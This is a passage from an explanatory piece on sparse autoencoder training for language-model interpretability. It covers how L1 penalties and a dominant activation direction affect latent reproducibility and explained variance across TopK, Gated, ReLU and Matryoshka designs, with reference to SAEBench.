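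An L1 penalty favors the first solution, because it adds 10λ to the loss for the first and 20λ for the second. When Delisle and Tan added a small L1 penalty to TopK on GPT-2, the shared portion of the top 50 rose from 6% to 95%, while L0 and reconstruction changed by less than 1%. Gated SAEs are erratic because their L1 penalty applies only to the gate values.

The same dominant direction distorts explained variance by making substantial differences between designs look trivial. On Pythia-160M, if two designs both reconstruct that direction well but leave 10% and 15% of the remaining variance unexplained, their explained variance would be about 99.3% and 99.0%.

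SAEBench's main results are probably less exposed to this problem. None of the five designs shows the reversal on Gemma 2 2B. The training setup that Ghosh and colleagues took from SAEBench also discards the token that starts each text and any activation more than ten times the reference size. For other language models, researchers can remove the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards. Doing so raised the shared portion of the top 50 to between 64% and 100% in every affected combination of model and design.

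A latent that reappears in every training run may still not match a concept the language model uses. For example, a "starts with E" latent could miss "elephant" every time. ReLU SAEs show more of this failure, called absorption, than any other design in SAEBench. Reproducibility does show that the loss and the data determine the latent, which matters to anyone who wants to publish a claim about it.

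Delisle and Tan didn't test Matryoshka SAEs. The usual version uses BatchTopK's selection rule and doesn't penalize latent values, so it may well have the same problem. The smallest prefix, with 2,048 latents, has plenty of room for tilted ones, even though nesting requires it to reconstruct the dominant direction by itself.
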